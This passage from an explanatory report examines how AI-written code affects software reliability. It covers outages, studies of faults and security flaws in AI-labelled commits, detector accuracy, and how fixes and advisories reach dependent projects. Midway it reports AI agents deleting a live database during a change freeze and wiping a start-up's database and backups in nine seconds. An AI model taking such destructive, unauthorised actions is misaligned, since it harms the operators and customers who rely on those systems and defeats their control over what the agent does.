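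According to Microsoft (2026), three conditions triggered the fault in November: maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North America had reached its busiest hours. Microsoft calls this combination normal for the service. As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

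This fault went undetected through three months of worldwide traffic, far more than any canary would handle. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. An AI-written fault of the same kind would have been just as hard to find.

### What a rollback cannot undo

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It lasted that long partly because the fault was old. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, explained that the company's normal rollback and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. A rollback works best on the latest release. After three months, the old version lacks every improvement and security fix made since, and other programs may have come to rely on those. Microsoft's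 engineers had to write a new update that restored only the old behaviour.

Some of the effects remained after the service came back. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some messages never reached their recipients. A sender who got a failure notice could resend the message, but a rollback could not make it arrive on time.

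Wrong data can be harder to deal with than missing data. Suppose the new rounding routine stores incorrect parcel sizes for two days before anyone notices. Restoring the old program stops new errors, but the wrong sizes remain in the records, and the courier may already have billed customers from them. The firm could restore a backup from before the change, but would then lose two days of genuine records. It would probably have to recalculate each size from the original picture, if it kept the pictures. If a change converts stored data to a new format, the old program may also be unable to read what the new one has written.

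Once data has leaked, the operator can only limit the consequences, for example by replacing leaked passwords. It can't replace a customer's home address or medical history.

A canary reduces all these harms by limiting how many people encounter the fault. If a fault gives one request in a thousand a wrong answer, a canary with 1% of the traffic in the earlier example produces about 42 wrong answers in an hour, while the full service would produce 100,000 in a day. The operator protects most customers by exposing a few, most of whom don't know they are part of a test. That seems reasonable if the worst outcome is a page that fails to load, but much less so if the new code can delete files.

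### AI use, speed and instability

DORA's 2025 survey is the best-known attempt to measure whether AI makes software delivery less reliable. Its *instability* measure combines the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair or reversal, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned and follow an incident. Its *throughput* measure covers how quickly and how often changes go live, and how fast teams recover from a failed deployment.

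DORA measured AI adoption by combining answers to three questions: how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It estimated that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who had adopted AI more would report higher throughput and better code quality, but also more instability. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% rise in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput. AI adoption was therefore linked to more instability in both years, but its link with throughput reversed.

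The survey measured what people said about their teams. No one examined records of failures or traced a failed deployment to AI-written code. DORA calls the survey a snapshot, and its statistical model can adjust only for differences the survey measured. For example, teams with unreliable systems might turn to AI for help, which would produce the same link. The results also predate the widespread use of AI agents. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents never let an agent work on its own.

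Instability can rise without the code getting worse, because both ratios count deployments, and a larger deployment contains more changes that could fail. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment with five changes fails 4.9% of the time and one with six fails 5.9% of the time. DORA's sample calculation of the costs of AI adoption uses a similar rise in the change fail rate, from 5% to 6%, though both figures are assumed rather than measured. InfoQ (2026) reports that this one-point rise costs the imaginary company in the calculation $344,000 in extra downtime.

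Some companies that sell software for tracking engineers' work have published much larger numbers. Woodruff cites one of them, Faros AI, which found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily, based on data from about 22,000 developers. Data from working systems avoids some problems of surveys, but one vendor's customers are not a random sample, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways at the same time.

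DORA interprets its findings as evidence that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that combined good speed with low instability, which shows that teams can have both. Spotify tried to strengthen its checks by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks after AI helped it more than double the number of changes it merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

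### Outages linked to AI-assisted changes

The most disputed cases come from Amazon. In one week of March 2026, its shopping site had several serious outages. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon called engineers to a meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that the newspaper also saw a later version without the reference to AI.

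Amazon disputed this account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company also told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review and denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

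The two accounts are partly compatible, since "AI-assisted" can describe an engineer who acts on an AI's advice but writes every line by hand. They still disagree about how many incidents involved AI. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which without the company's internal reviews.

In an earlier dispute, the Financial Times linked Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engadget reported in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* that the disruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon called it "an extremely limited event" that affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

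Employees described a second incident and said that in both cases the engineers had not needed the approval from another person that is normally required. Amazon replied that the second incident had not affected any AWS service that customers use, that Kiro asks for permission before acting by default, and that the engineer in the December case had broader access rights than expected. Amazon regards this as an access control mistake, not a failure of AI. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports both accounts. Both can be true, because an agent with an engineer's full access can do anything that engineer could, and without a second approval nobody else has a chance to stop it.

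Woodruff mentions two more destructive cases in which agents acted directly on live systems. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. In April 2026, another agent deleted a start-up's database and all of its backup volumes with a single command in nine seconds. Requiring approval before a merge could not have prevented either deletion, because the agents were running commands, not proposing code.

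Woodruff argues that people now ship AI-written code faster than they can review it, but he concedes that he cannot name one outage that such code caused. This is limited evidence of safety, because companies seldom publish who or what wrote a faulty line. They may not even know, because labels on AI-written code often go missing. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Even if that figure is right, it is not a failure rate, since one outage among thousands of changes would put a company in that group.

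AI can also cause outages by finding faults in existing code. In the same month as the Microsoft failure, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and so did an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these outages to badly implemented patches for security flaws, according to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*. AI models had been finding such flaws faster than companies could repair them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work on the patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

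Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw immediately. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. A longer canary might have caught some of the bad patches, but servers waiting for the repair would have stayed vulnerable for longer.

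## What has been measured in AI-written code after it was merged

Public projects make it easier to study how often AI-written code goes wrong, which news reports of outages cannot establish. Several research groups have searched these projects' public histories for commits that carry an AI tool's name and checked what happened to the code afterwards. Their results depend a good deal on which AI-written code they could recognise and what they compared it with.

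### Faults in labelled AI commits

The study behind the librealsense example covers the most projects. Liu and colleagues found 6,699 GitHub repositories that had at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and at least one commit with an AI tool's mark. They kept only commits from the five most common tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) and dropped those they could not analyse. That left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

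They ran *static analysis* tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on every changed file before and after the commit. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue introduced by the commit. They then looked for the same issue in the newest version of the project.

The tools flagged 484,366 introduced issues. Of these, 89.3% were *code smells*, patterns that make code harder to maintain but do not usually break it, such as unused variables. Errors that can make a program fail accounted for 6.0% and security issues for 4.7%. Overall, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue. The rate ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though people may use different AI tools for different kinds of work.

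Undefined names, the fault in librealsense, made up 82% of the errors that can make a program fail. But all 28,931 of those errors came from 1,650 commits, or about one commit in 180. Code that uses a library dozens of times but never loads it can produce a warning for each use, so the total probably exaggerates the number of separate mistakes. In one case, Devin used an undefined name in a function in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, and a program that called the function would have crashed. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Liu and colleagues do not report whether anyone's program crashed in that time.

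The 22,687 security issues came from 1.7% of the commits. The most common was building a file's location from text that an outsider might control, which can let the outsider reach other files on the computer. In Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database command, so an attacker could have added their own commands. That code stayed in the project for several weeks. AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, but they removed slightly more code smells than they introduced. However, a security warning marks a risky pattern, which an attacker cannot always exploit.

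Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the newest version. The survival rate varied little with age, at 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. Projects may therefore tend to remove an issue soon or leave it for a long time, although the older and newer issues also come from different projects and tools. The study gives no separate survival rate for security issues.

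Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one warning in seven was a false alarm and that the tracking had misjudged survival in about 15% of cases. The reported survival rate may also be too low. The search covered every branch of each repository, so it could include commits that were never merged. An issue in such a commit would be missing from the main code and would count as resolved, as would an issue in a file deleted for unrelated reasons.

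Liu and colleagues chose not to compare these commits with human ones, because a commit without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. Their figures cover only what labelled AI commits bring into projects, so a maintainer cannot use them to judge whether a human colleague would have done better.

### AI and human code compared

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared how often merged pull requests from agents and humans needed a repair, accepting an imperfect human baseline. They searched the 30 days after each merge for a bug fix that touched at least one of the same files, then used people and a language model to check whether it repaired that particular change. In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, an agent's change was about 1.6 times as likely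 to need one.

At those rates, 1,000 merged changes written by agents would lead to about 37 fixes, compared with 23 for changes written by people. If agents also let the project merge three times as many changes, the number of fixes would rise to about 110, with the extra volume adding more fixes than the difference in quality.

Counting fixes misses faults that nobody notices. Some of the gap could also reflect quicker repairs instead of more faults. When an agent wrote the original change, the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes, and a programmer who can hand a repair to an agent has less reason to put it off beyond the 30 days.

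In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 active projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They recorded when a later commit changed or removed each line and sorted those commits by purpose. They also ran security tools on each commit as it arrived. The table gives the rate for agents' code divided by the rate for people's, so 1 means no difference. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

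| What happened to the code | Agents' rate relative to people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change or removal | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Change by a bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Change by a security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Removal by a revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |
| Security warning in the source code | 1.14 | 1.08 to 1.21 |
| Severe security warning in the source code | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |
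| Known flaw in a dependency | 1.10 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| Severe known flaw in a dependency | 1.15 | 1.08 to 1.23 |

Agents' lines changed about as often as people's overall, but more of the changes were bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. It is unclear whether projects revert agents' code more often than people's, because the interval runs from about half the human rate to three and a half times it. The evidence on security warnings is firmer, although the warnings again mark risky patterns, not confirmed holes. The last two rows cover flaws in other people's code, which an agent brings in by choosing a vulnerable version of a package.

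How soon agents' lines were changed, relative to people's, varied widely between projects. Agents' lines changed relatively sooner in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For every ten percentage points more merged without review, the relative rate of change was about 6% higher. This may mean that review catches bad changes before they are merged, but projects that review less could also differ in other ways. Together, all the project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation. They also found that when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher.

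Both comparisons count unmarked AI-written code as human-written. If AI code does need more fixes, this makes the measured gap too small.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a more favourable result for agents. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had modified 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's. Within the same projects, agents' lines changed at 0.83 times the rate of people's.

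That result holds only when every pull request counts equally. Rahman and colleagues explain why this matters with an imaginary project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, and the other 99 add ten lines each. A week later, somebody reformats the 10,000 lines and leaves the rest alone, which changes 91% of the human-written lines but only 1% of the human pull requests. When the researchers gave every line in their real data the same weight, so that a few huge pull requests dominated, they found no significant difference between agents and people.

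In November the same researchers tested how much such choices affect the answer by analysing the same set of pull requests in 88 ways (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). Code from agents that a developer directs, mostly Copilot, usually lasted longer than human code, whichever way they measured it. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks, the answer depended on the statistical method. When they treated lines from the same project as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner than people's. When they allowed for one commit often changing many lines of a project at once, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce.

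They also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. Again they found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, but whether agents' code received more fixes depended on how they identified fixes. Researchers often sort commits by searching their messages for keywords, which can produce large errors. In one test, a rule that looked for "auth", as in "authentication", also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that names an AI tool. As a result, the rule labelled commits that changed agents' code as security or testing work far more often than it should have.

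Xia and Miller labeled commits using keyword rules and a language model, and the results closely matched the labels one of them gave 100 commits by hand. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked individual fixes and found a similar gap, so the finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes has reasonable support. How long a line lasts may also be a poor measure of quality, since people can leave code alone because it works or because nobody wants to touch it. Much of this evidence comes from agents released in early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

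### Flaws that reached public advisories

Security flaws that maintainers have confirmed and repaired are better evidence of harm than warnings from a tool. Many get a public notice, called an *advisory*, and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue. SSLab, a software security laboratory at Georgia Tech, uses its *Vibe Security Radar* to try to find the flaws that AI introduced.

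Vibe Security Radar collects advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses *git blame*, a command that finds the last commit to change a given line, to trace the faulty lines to the commit that introduced them. If that commit carries the mark of an AI tool, a language model identifies the flaw from the fix and checks whether the earlier commit caused it. Vibe Security Radar includes this check because a commit can change the same file without having anything to do with the flaw.

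The invoice page in the earlier example let one courier read another's prices because the agent left out a check. The repair may only add new lines, in which case there is no old line to trace and the program has to work from the code around them. If the agent had instead written a faulty check, the repair would change that line, and git blame would lead to the agent's commit.

By 24 March 2026 the radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 to AI tools. It rated 43 of the 78 as high or critical in severity. It could find a fix for only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, so it could not trace the rest. Georgia Tech's April article, *Bad Vibes*, gives a slightly lower total of 74 advisories linked to AI tools.

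Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count of 78 is a lower bound and not a ratio. Dividing it by 46,831 would not give the share of flaws that AI causes, because the cases that the radar did not link to AI include flaws from AI tools that left no mark, as well as flaws that people wrote. Calculating a failure rate would require a complete count and the amount of AI-written code in the projects covered.

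Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. He bases this partly on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and its developers rely heavily on AI, but they have removed most of the marks, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. This makes a large undercount likely, but OpenClaw is so unusual that it is a weak basis for estimating the undercount in other projects. The missing marks also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code appears most often in the radar's results, and Zhao attributes this mostly to the signature it always leaves.

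The radar counted six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The increase may reflect more AI-written code in which to find flaws, rather than worse code. In Khosravani and Mockus's census of commits, the labelled AI share in projects that used agents roughly quadrupled between December and March. One project can also change the totals a lot. Five of the ten newest cases on the radar's page in March were in OpenClaw.

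The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 1,550 high-severity and critical CVEs from notable organisations in June and about 2,500 in July. The June figure was more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at finding security flaws. A later rise in the radar's count could come from the same searching, even if the quality of new code stayed the same.

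### Trying to recognise unlabelled code

Much AI-written code isn't labelled, so some researchers try to recognise it from the code itself. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined several detectors of AI-written text and applied them to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

There was no significant difference in severity between flaws in code that the detector labelled AI and flaws in code that it labelled human. The median scores were 7.00 for AI and 7.10 for human on a ten-point scale, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.091). But flaws in the code labelled AI were more often open to attack over a network (86.8%, compared with 80.8% for code labelled human).

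Both results depend on a detector that was right only 72% of the time in the researchers' own test. They tested it on equal numbers of AI-written and human files. It recognised 72% of the AI files but also wrongly labelled about 29% of the human ones, judging by the accuracy figures in the paper. Let π be the true share of AI-written files, r the share of AI files that the detector recognises and f the share of human files that it mislabels. The share it will label as AI is

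q = πr + (1 − π)f.

The detector labels 29% of files as AI even when a project contains no AI-written code (π = 0). Wang and colleagues report AI shares of 25.4% for Java and 27.3% for C, both below 29%, so their results are compatible with there being no AI-written Java or C.

The results for 2022 are stranger. The paper puts AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout that year. If this refers to the share of code that the detector labelled as AI, one can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share:

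π = (q − f) / (r − f).

This gives roughly 70% to 90%. AI cannot have written most of the code in popular projects in 2022, because GitHub only put Copilot on general sale that June and ChatGPT came out that November. The detector almost certainly mislabels far more than 29% of real human code. The test would not have revealed this, because its human examples all dated from 2008 to 2010 and programmers' style has changed since then.

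Mislabelling makes the two groups of flaws look more alike than they are. If AI wrote 20% of the flawed code and the detector did as well as in the test, only about 39% of the flaws it labelled as AI-written would have come from AI. That much mislabelling could easily hide a real difference in severity, so the p-value of 0.091 is poor evidence that AI's flaws are no worse than people's.

Programming language may explain the difference in network attacks, and the published comparison does not adjust for it. The detector labelled 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, compared with 27% of C files. Programmers use TypeScript mostly for websites, which attackers usually reach over a network. The flaws labelled AI-written may therefore be more exposed to network attacks because more of them are in web code.

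The paper's abstract also claims that when review is shallow, faults that AI introduced last longer and spread to more files and repositories. The body of the paper does not measure how thoroughly anyone reviewed the code, how long the faults lasted or how far they spread. The paper also contradicts itself. One part reports that AI introduced a larger share of flaws than it fixed in every language, while another reports that it fixed more than it introduced throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

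### Faults have not been followed into dependents

None of these studies follows code past the repository into published packages or the programs that depend on them. This is true of the six studies of merged agent code whose designs Rahman and colleagues compare, including their own, and of Liu and colleagues' study and the Vibe Security Radar. The figures therefore measure how often AI-written faults get into shared software, but not how many people those faults reach.

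One of the radar's cases links Devin to a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that manufacturers build into small devices. Someone with physical access to an affected device could disturb its processor at the right moment and recover secret keys. The advisory identifies the faulty code, but counting the devices that contain it would require knowing which products use wolfSSL, which versions they include and whether they use the affected functions on that kind of processor. These are the same shares as in the formula for exposure, and manufacturers do not publish most of them.

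Researchers could learn more from packages in public registries. For each AI-linked flaw, they could identify the programs whose dependency version ranges allowed the faulty version, then check which of those programs called the faulty function, as earlier researchers did for npm and Java packages. With 78 cases, most of the work would be checking the programs. A handful of flaws in popular libraries might well account for nearly all the exposure.

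### The same flaw in unrelated projects

Even a complete map of dependents would leave out some of the ways a flaw can spread. Suppose two courier companies with no software in common each ask the same AI model for a page that shows customers their invoices. Neither page checks that an invoice belongs to the person asking for it. Both companies now have the same flaw because they used the same model.

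If the model leaves out the check in 2% of cases, and 100,000 projects use it to write such a page, about 2,000 will get the flaw. If reviewers catch 70% of these cases, about 600 projects will merge it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mistake the model makes fairly rarely can end up in many projects. Reviewers who check the page with the same model may also miss the flaw, because the model may overlook it again.

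Zhao makes this argument from experience with the radar. He told Georgia Tech that millions of developers use the same models, so the same bugs turn up in different projects, and someone who finds a pattern in one "can scan for it across thousands of repositories". The radar's published figures do not include a count of these repeats. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that nearly identical insecure code recurs in unrelated projects, but they do not measure this in the body of their paper.

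Liu and colleagues found 8,677 instances of a risky way of building file paths, and all five AI tools produced broadly the same mix of issues. This is some indirect evidence that the tools have common habits, but one warning rule can match thousands of lines that have little else in common.

Two of the radar's OpenClaw cases involve similar mistakes in checking a list of approved people. OpenClaw can receive messages from several chat services, and its users can list the people it should accept instructions from. The code for Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat service, should have compared only account IDs but also accepted display names, so an attacker could get in by setting their display name to an approved person's ID. In the code for Synology Chat, an empty list let everyone in. The radar links both flaws to Claude Code, though the details differ and both cases come from one project.

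To measure recurrence properly, researchers could ask one model for the same routine many times, see which flaws it repeats, and then search unrelated projects for them. People also repeat each other's mistakes, often from an old tutorial or an answer on a programming website. AI probably makes this worse because a few models now write code for a very large number of projects. But it could also help, because a developer who corrects a model improves all the code that model writes afterwards, though not the code it has already written.

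Programmers often copy another project's files directly into their own instead of installing the package. This older way of spreading code is called *vendoring*, and any AI-written flaws in the files are copied too. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 34.1% of the lines in human pull requests were in folders for vendored or tool-generated files, compared with under 4% of the lines in agents' pull requests.

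So copying on this scale seems to be done mainly by people, at least in projects from 2025. The figure does not separate copied files from generated ones, and a few very large pull requests account for much of it. It also counts only files in recognisable folders, so it leaves out cases where a programmer pastes one function into an ordinary file or an agent reproduces a function it has read elsewhere. Nobody knows how much of the copied code was originally written by AI.

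The third route is through model training. AI developers train coding models largely on public code, and the AI-written code that projects merge becomes part of it. A later model trained on this code could learn to repeat a flaw that an earlier model wrote.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that models learn insecure patterns from flawed public code. They suspect that this explains the flaws they found, but did not test it. AI-written flaws merged into public projects could plausibly enter a later model's training data and reappear in its output, but none of these studies traces a flaw along that path.

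It is also uncertain whether the loop would make code worse over time. Let h be the share of people's new routines that contain a certain flaw, and let s be the share of all new routines that AI writes. Suppose that each new model learns from the latest code and produces the flaw k times as often as that code contains it. If the current share with the flaw is F, the next share will be

(1 − s)h + skF.

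As long as sk is below 1, repeating this brings the share towards

(1 − s)h / (1 − sk).

If models repeat the flaw as often as it appears in their training code, k is 1 and the share settles at h, the same as if people wrote all the code. If AI writes half the new code and k is 1.2, the share settles at 1.25h. If training methods that reward working, secure code bring k down to 0.5, the share settles at about 0.67h at the same AI share. The loop therefore makes the flaw more common only if models write it more often than it appears in the code they learn from. This calculation leaves out that model developers filter their training code and keep a great deal of old code in it.

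Advisories do not reach copies made in any of these ways. An advisory names a package and its affected versions, and automated tools compare that name with the list of packages a project has installed. The second courier company's invoice page has a different name or, more likely, no public name. A vendored file is often not on the list. A model trained on a project's code does not change when the code is fixed.

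To warn everyone whose code has the same flaw, somebody would have to find each copy and contact its owner. Many copies are in private code that outsiders cannot search. In public code, the variable names and layout may differ enough that a search for the original text finds nothing. An attacker has an easier task, because the first project's advisory and repair describe the flaw, and the attacker needs to find only one other project with the same flaw.

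## How faults are found and fixes travel

A project that installs a package instead of copying its code can receive a fix as a new version. But someone must first notice the fault, and then several people who may never have met must act in turn.

### From a failure to an installed repair

In the imagined parcel business, a clerk sees the counter software crash. She pushes the camera's cable back in, restarts the program and tells nobody, since the software works again. Some weeks later another courier complains to the measuring firm. An engineer there reads the error log, traces the crash to an undefined name in the camera library and reports it to the library's maintainer. The maintainer adds the definition and publishes version 2.4.1. The measuring firm still has to update the library in its software, and the couriers have to install the updated software.

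Someone who finds a security flaw normally tells the maintainer privately, so that attackers don't hear of it before there is a fix. The maintainer then publishes a fixed version and an advisory. Many flaws also get an entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue. Dependabot and similar tools then alert projects that list the affected package. A crash in a camera library would normally get no advisory, so projects that depend on the library would have to learn of the fix from the release notes.

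A vulnerability report can stall almost immediately. *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a cryptographic flaw that one of the firm's engineers found in expo-secure-store in late 2022. An employee of Expo, the vendor, replied within a day and promised to forward the report. Trail of Bits heard nothing more, despite sending two reminders over the course of a year.

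### How long flaws stay hidden

Flaws usually go unreported for most of the time they exist. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks. Releasing a fix then took 4.4 weeks, and alerting dependent projects took another ten. Projects that applied the fix typically did so within a week. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,500 known flaws in npm packages. Half were still unfixed 4 years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version came out, and critical flaws were not fixed any sooner.

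These lifetimes are probably too long, because an advisory often lists every version before the repaired one as affected without anyone having checked when the flaw entered the code. On the other hand, the studies can count only flaws that somebody has found. They also measure a flaw's lifetime only up to its repair, while *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) points out that a user is exposed until the patch is installed on their machine.

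Most AI-written code has existed for less time than a flaw typically stays hidden. If flaws in AI-written code stay hidden as long as older flaws did, most of those merged in 2025 and 2026 have not yet been found, and the 78 cases that the Vibe Security Radar had linked to AI by March 2026 are an early count.

### More users, more harm and more reports

A fault in a popular library can hurt more people, but it also has more people to notice it. Let N be the number of users, f the number of failures each one has per day, and d the chance that a failure leads to a useful report. There are Nf failures a day, and it takes 1/d failures on average to produce a report, so the first report arrives after about

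1/(Nfd) days.

If users report a fraction d of failures, about 1/d failures will have happened by the first report, however many users there are. Suppose each user meets the fault once in 1,000 days and reports one failure in 100. The first report then takes about ten days with 10,000 users and about two and a half hours with a million. In both cases, about 100 failures have happened by the first report.

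The larger group has more failures between discovery and repair. If everyone waits 30 days for the fix, the 10,000 users will have about another 300 failures and the million users about another 30,000. For a crash, wide use speeds up discovery enough to offset the extra users, so most of the additional harm comes from slow repair.

This does not hold for silent security flaws, because d is close to zero. Honest customers never trigger the flaw in the invoice page that shows one courier another's prices, and an attacker who does has no reason to report it. A million honest users are therefore no more likely to find it than ten. A popular program is also a more attractive target.

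OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers reported it in April 2014. The flaw let strangers read parts of a server's memory while the server kept working normally. The backdoor in xz was found much sooner, but only because it slowed down logins.

Somebody usually has to read the code to find a silent flaw. In *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, Lohn (2018) assumed that people can find an obvious flaw by examining any part of the file, but a well-disguised one only by examining the exact lines. He used how often programmers changed the code of Firefox, Linux and glibc, a basic system library, to estimate how long each kind could last. Under these assumptions, the number of people running the code doesn't affect how long a flaw lasts. A disguised flaw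 could last a very long time in AI-written code that nobody reads closely at the merge or needs to change later.

### The wait for an advisory

Maintainers usually have a fix ready before a flaw is made public. Robinson and colleagues found that 83.1% of the npm flaws had a fix before publication, typically about 19 days before. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a share of about 82% in Java's Maven registry. For the rest, dependent projects had no fixed version to install for a few days to more than four months after the flaw became public.

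A repair in public code also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. People whose software depends on the code often don't know that the new version matters until they get an alert, and Dependabot normally sends one only after GitHub has reviewed the advisory. GitHub's reviewers find the right package, check which versions are affected and look for duplicates. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the release of the fixed version to the end of this review, for flaws published after June 2022. The median was two days if the project had published its own advisory on GitHub, and 28 days if the information came through the National Vulnerability Database.

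They also modelled the review as a queue, in which advisories arrive at random and reviewers take them in order. In such a queue the average time to get through is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured in advisories per day. Their fitted values were 3.433 for capacity and 3.413 for arrivals, which gives about 50 days. If arrivals rose by just 0.6%, they would exceed capacity and the queue would keep growing. A few extremely long waits pulled these fitted values close to the limit, so the real reviewers probably had more room than that. But the formula explains why a queue that has worked well for years can slow down abruptly.

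GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that private reports of flaws rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. The reviewers published 1,560 advisories in May, over five times their usual monthly output, and still fell behind. In a follow-up study, *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) tracked advisories that projects had published themselves. The median wait for GitHub's review grew from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September. GitHub reviews critical flaws first, but for many others a prompt fix could now go six weeks without triggering an alert.

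### Why dependents update late

Once a fixed version exists, projects that depend on the software often take months to install it. Hasan and colleagues matched 832 Maven flaws with the projects that used the vulnerable versions. In the 1,677 cases where they could date the update, the median delay after the fixed version came out was 85.6 days. These cases are only 3.8% of the exposures they found and exclude projects that had not updated, so the true delays are probably longer.

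Few of these projects seem to have updated in response to the flaw. In a sample of 171 related pull requests and issues, only 7% mentioned it. Most projects got the fix through ordinary maintenance. In the most common sequence, someone opened the pull request or issue 105 days after the flaw became public, and the project made the update the same day.

Dependabot can shorten that delay. Its security updates propose a new version when a dependency has a known flaw, while its version updates propose every new release.

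| Dependabot at the time of the update | Cases | Median delay | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Projects that turn on version updates may also be better maintained in other ways, so the bot may not account for the whole benefit. But version updates can help directly because they don't have to wait for an advisory. A project can receive a repair even if the maintainer never announces that it fixes a security flaw.

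The top 1% of flaws accounted for 38.6% of all exposures. A typical flaw reached nine projects, but the most widespread reached 4,386. Directly contacting the projects that depend on a handful of packages could therefore do a lot of good. For AI-written flaws, somebody would first have to identify those packages.

### Removing a version from a registry

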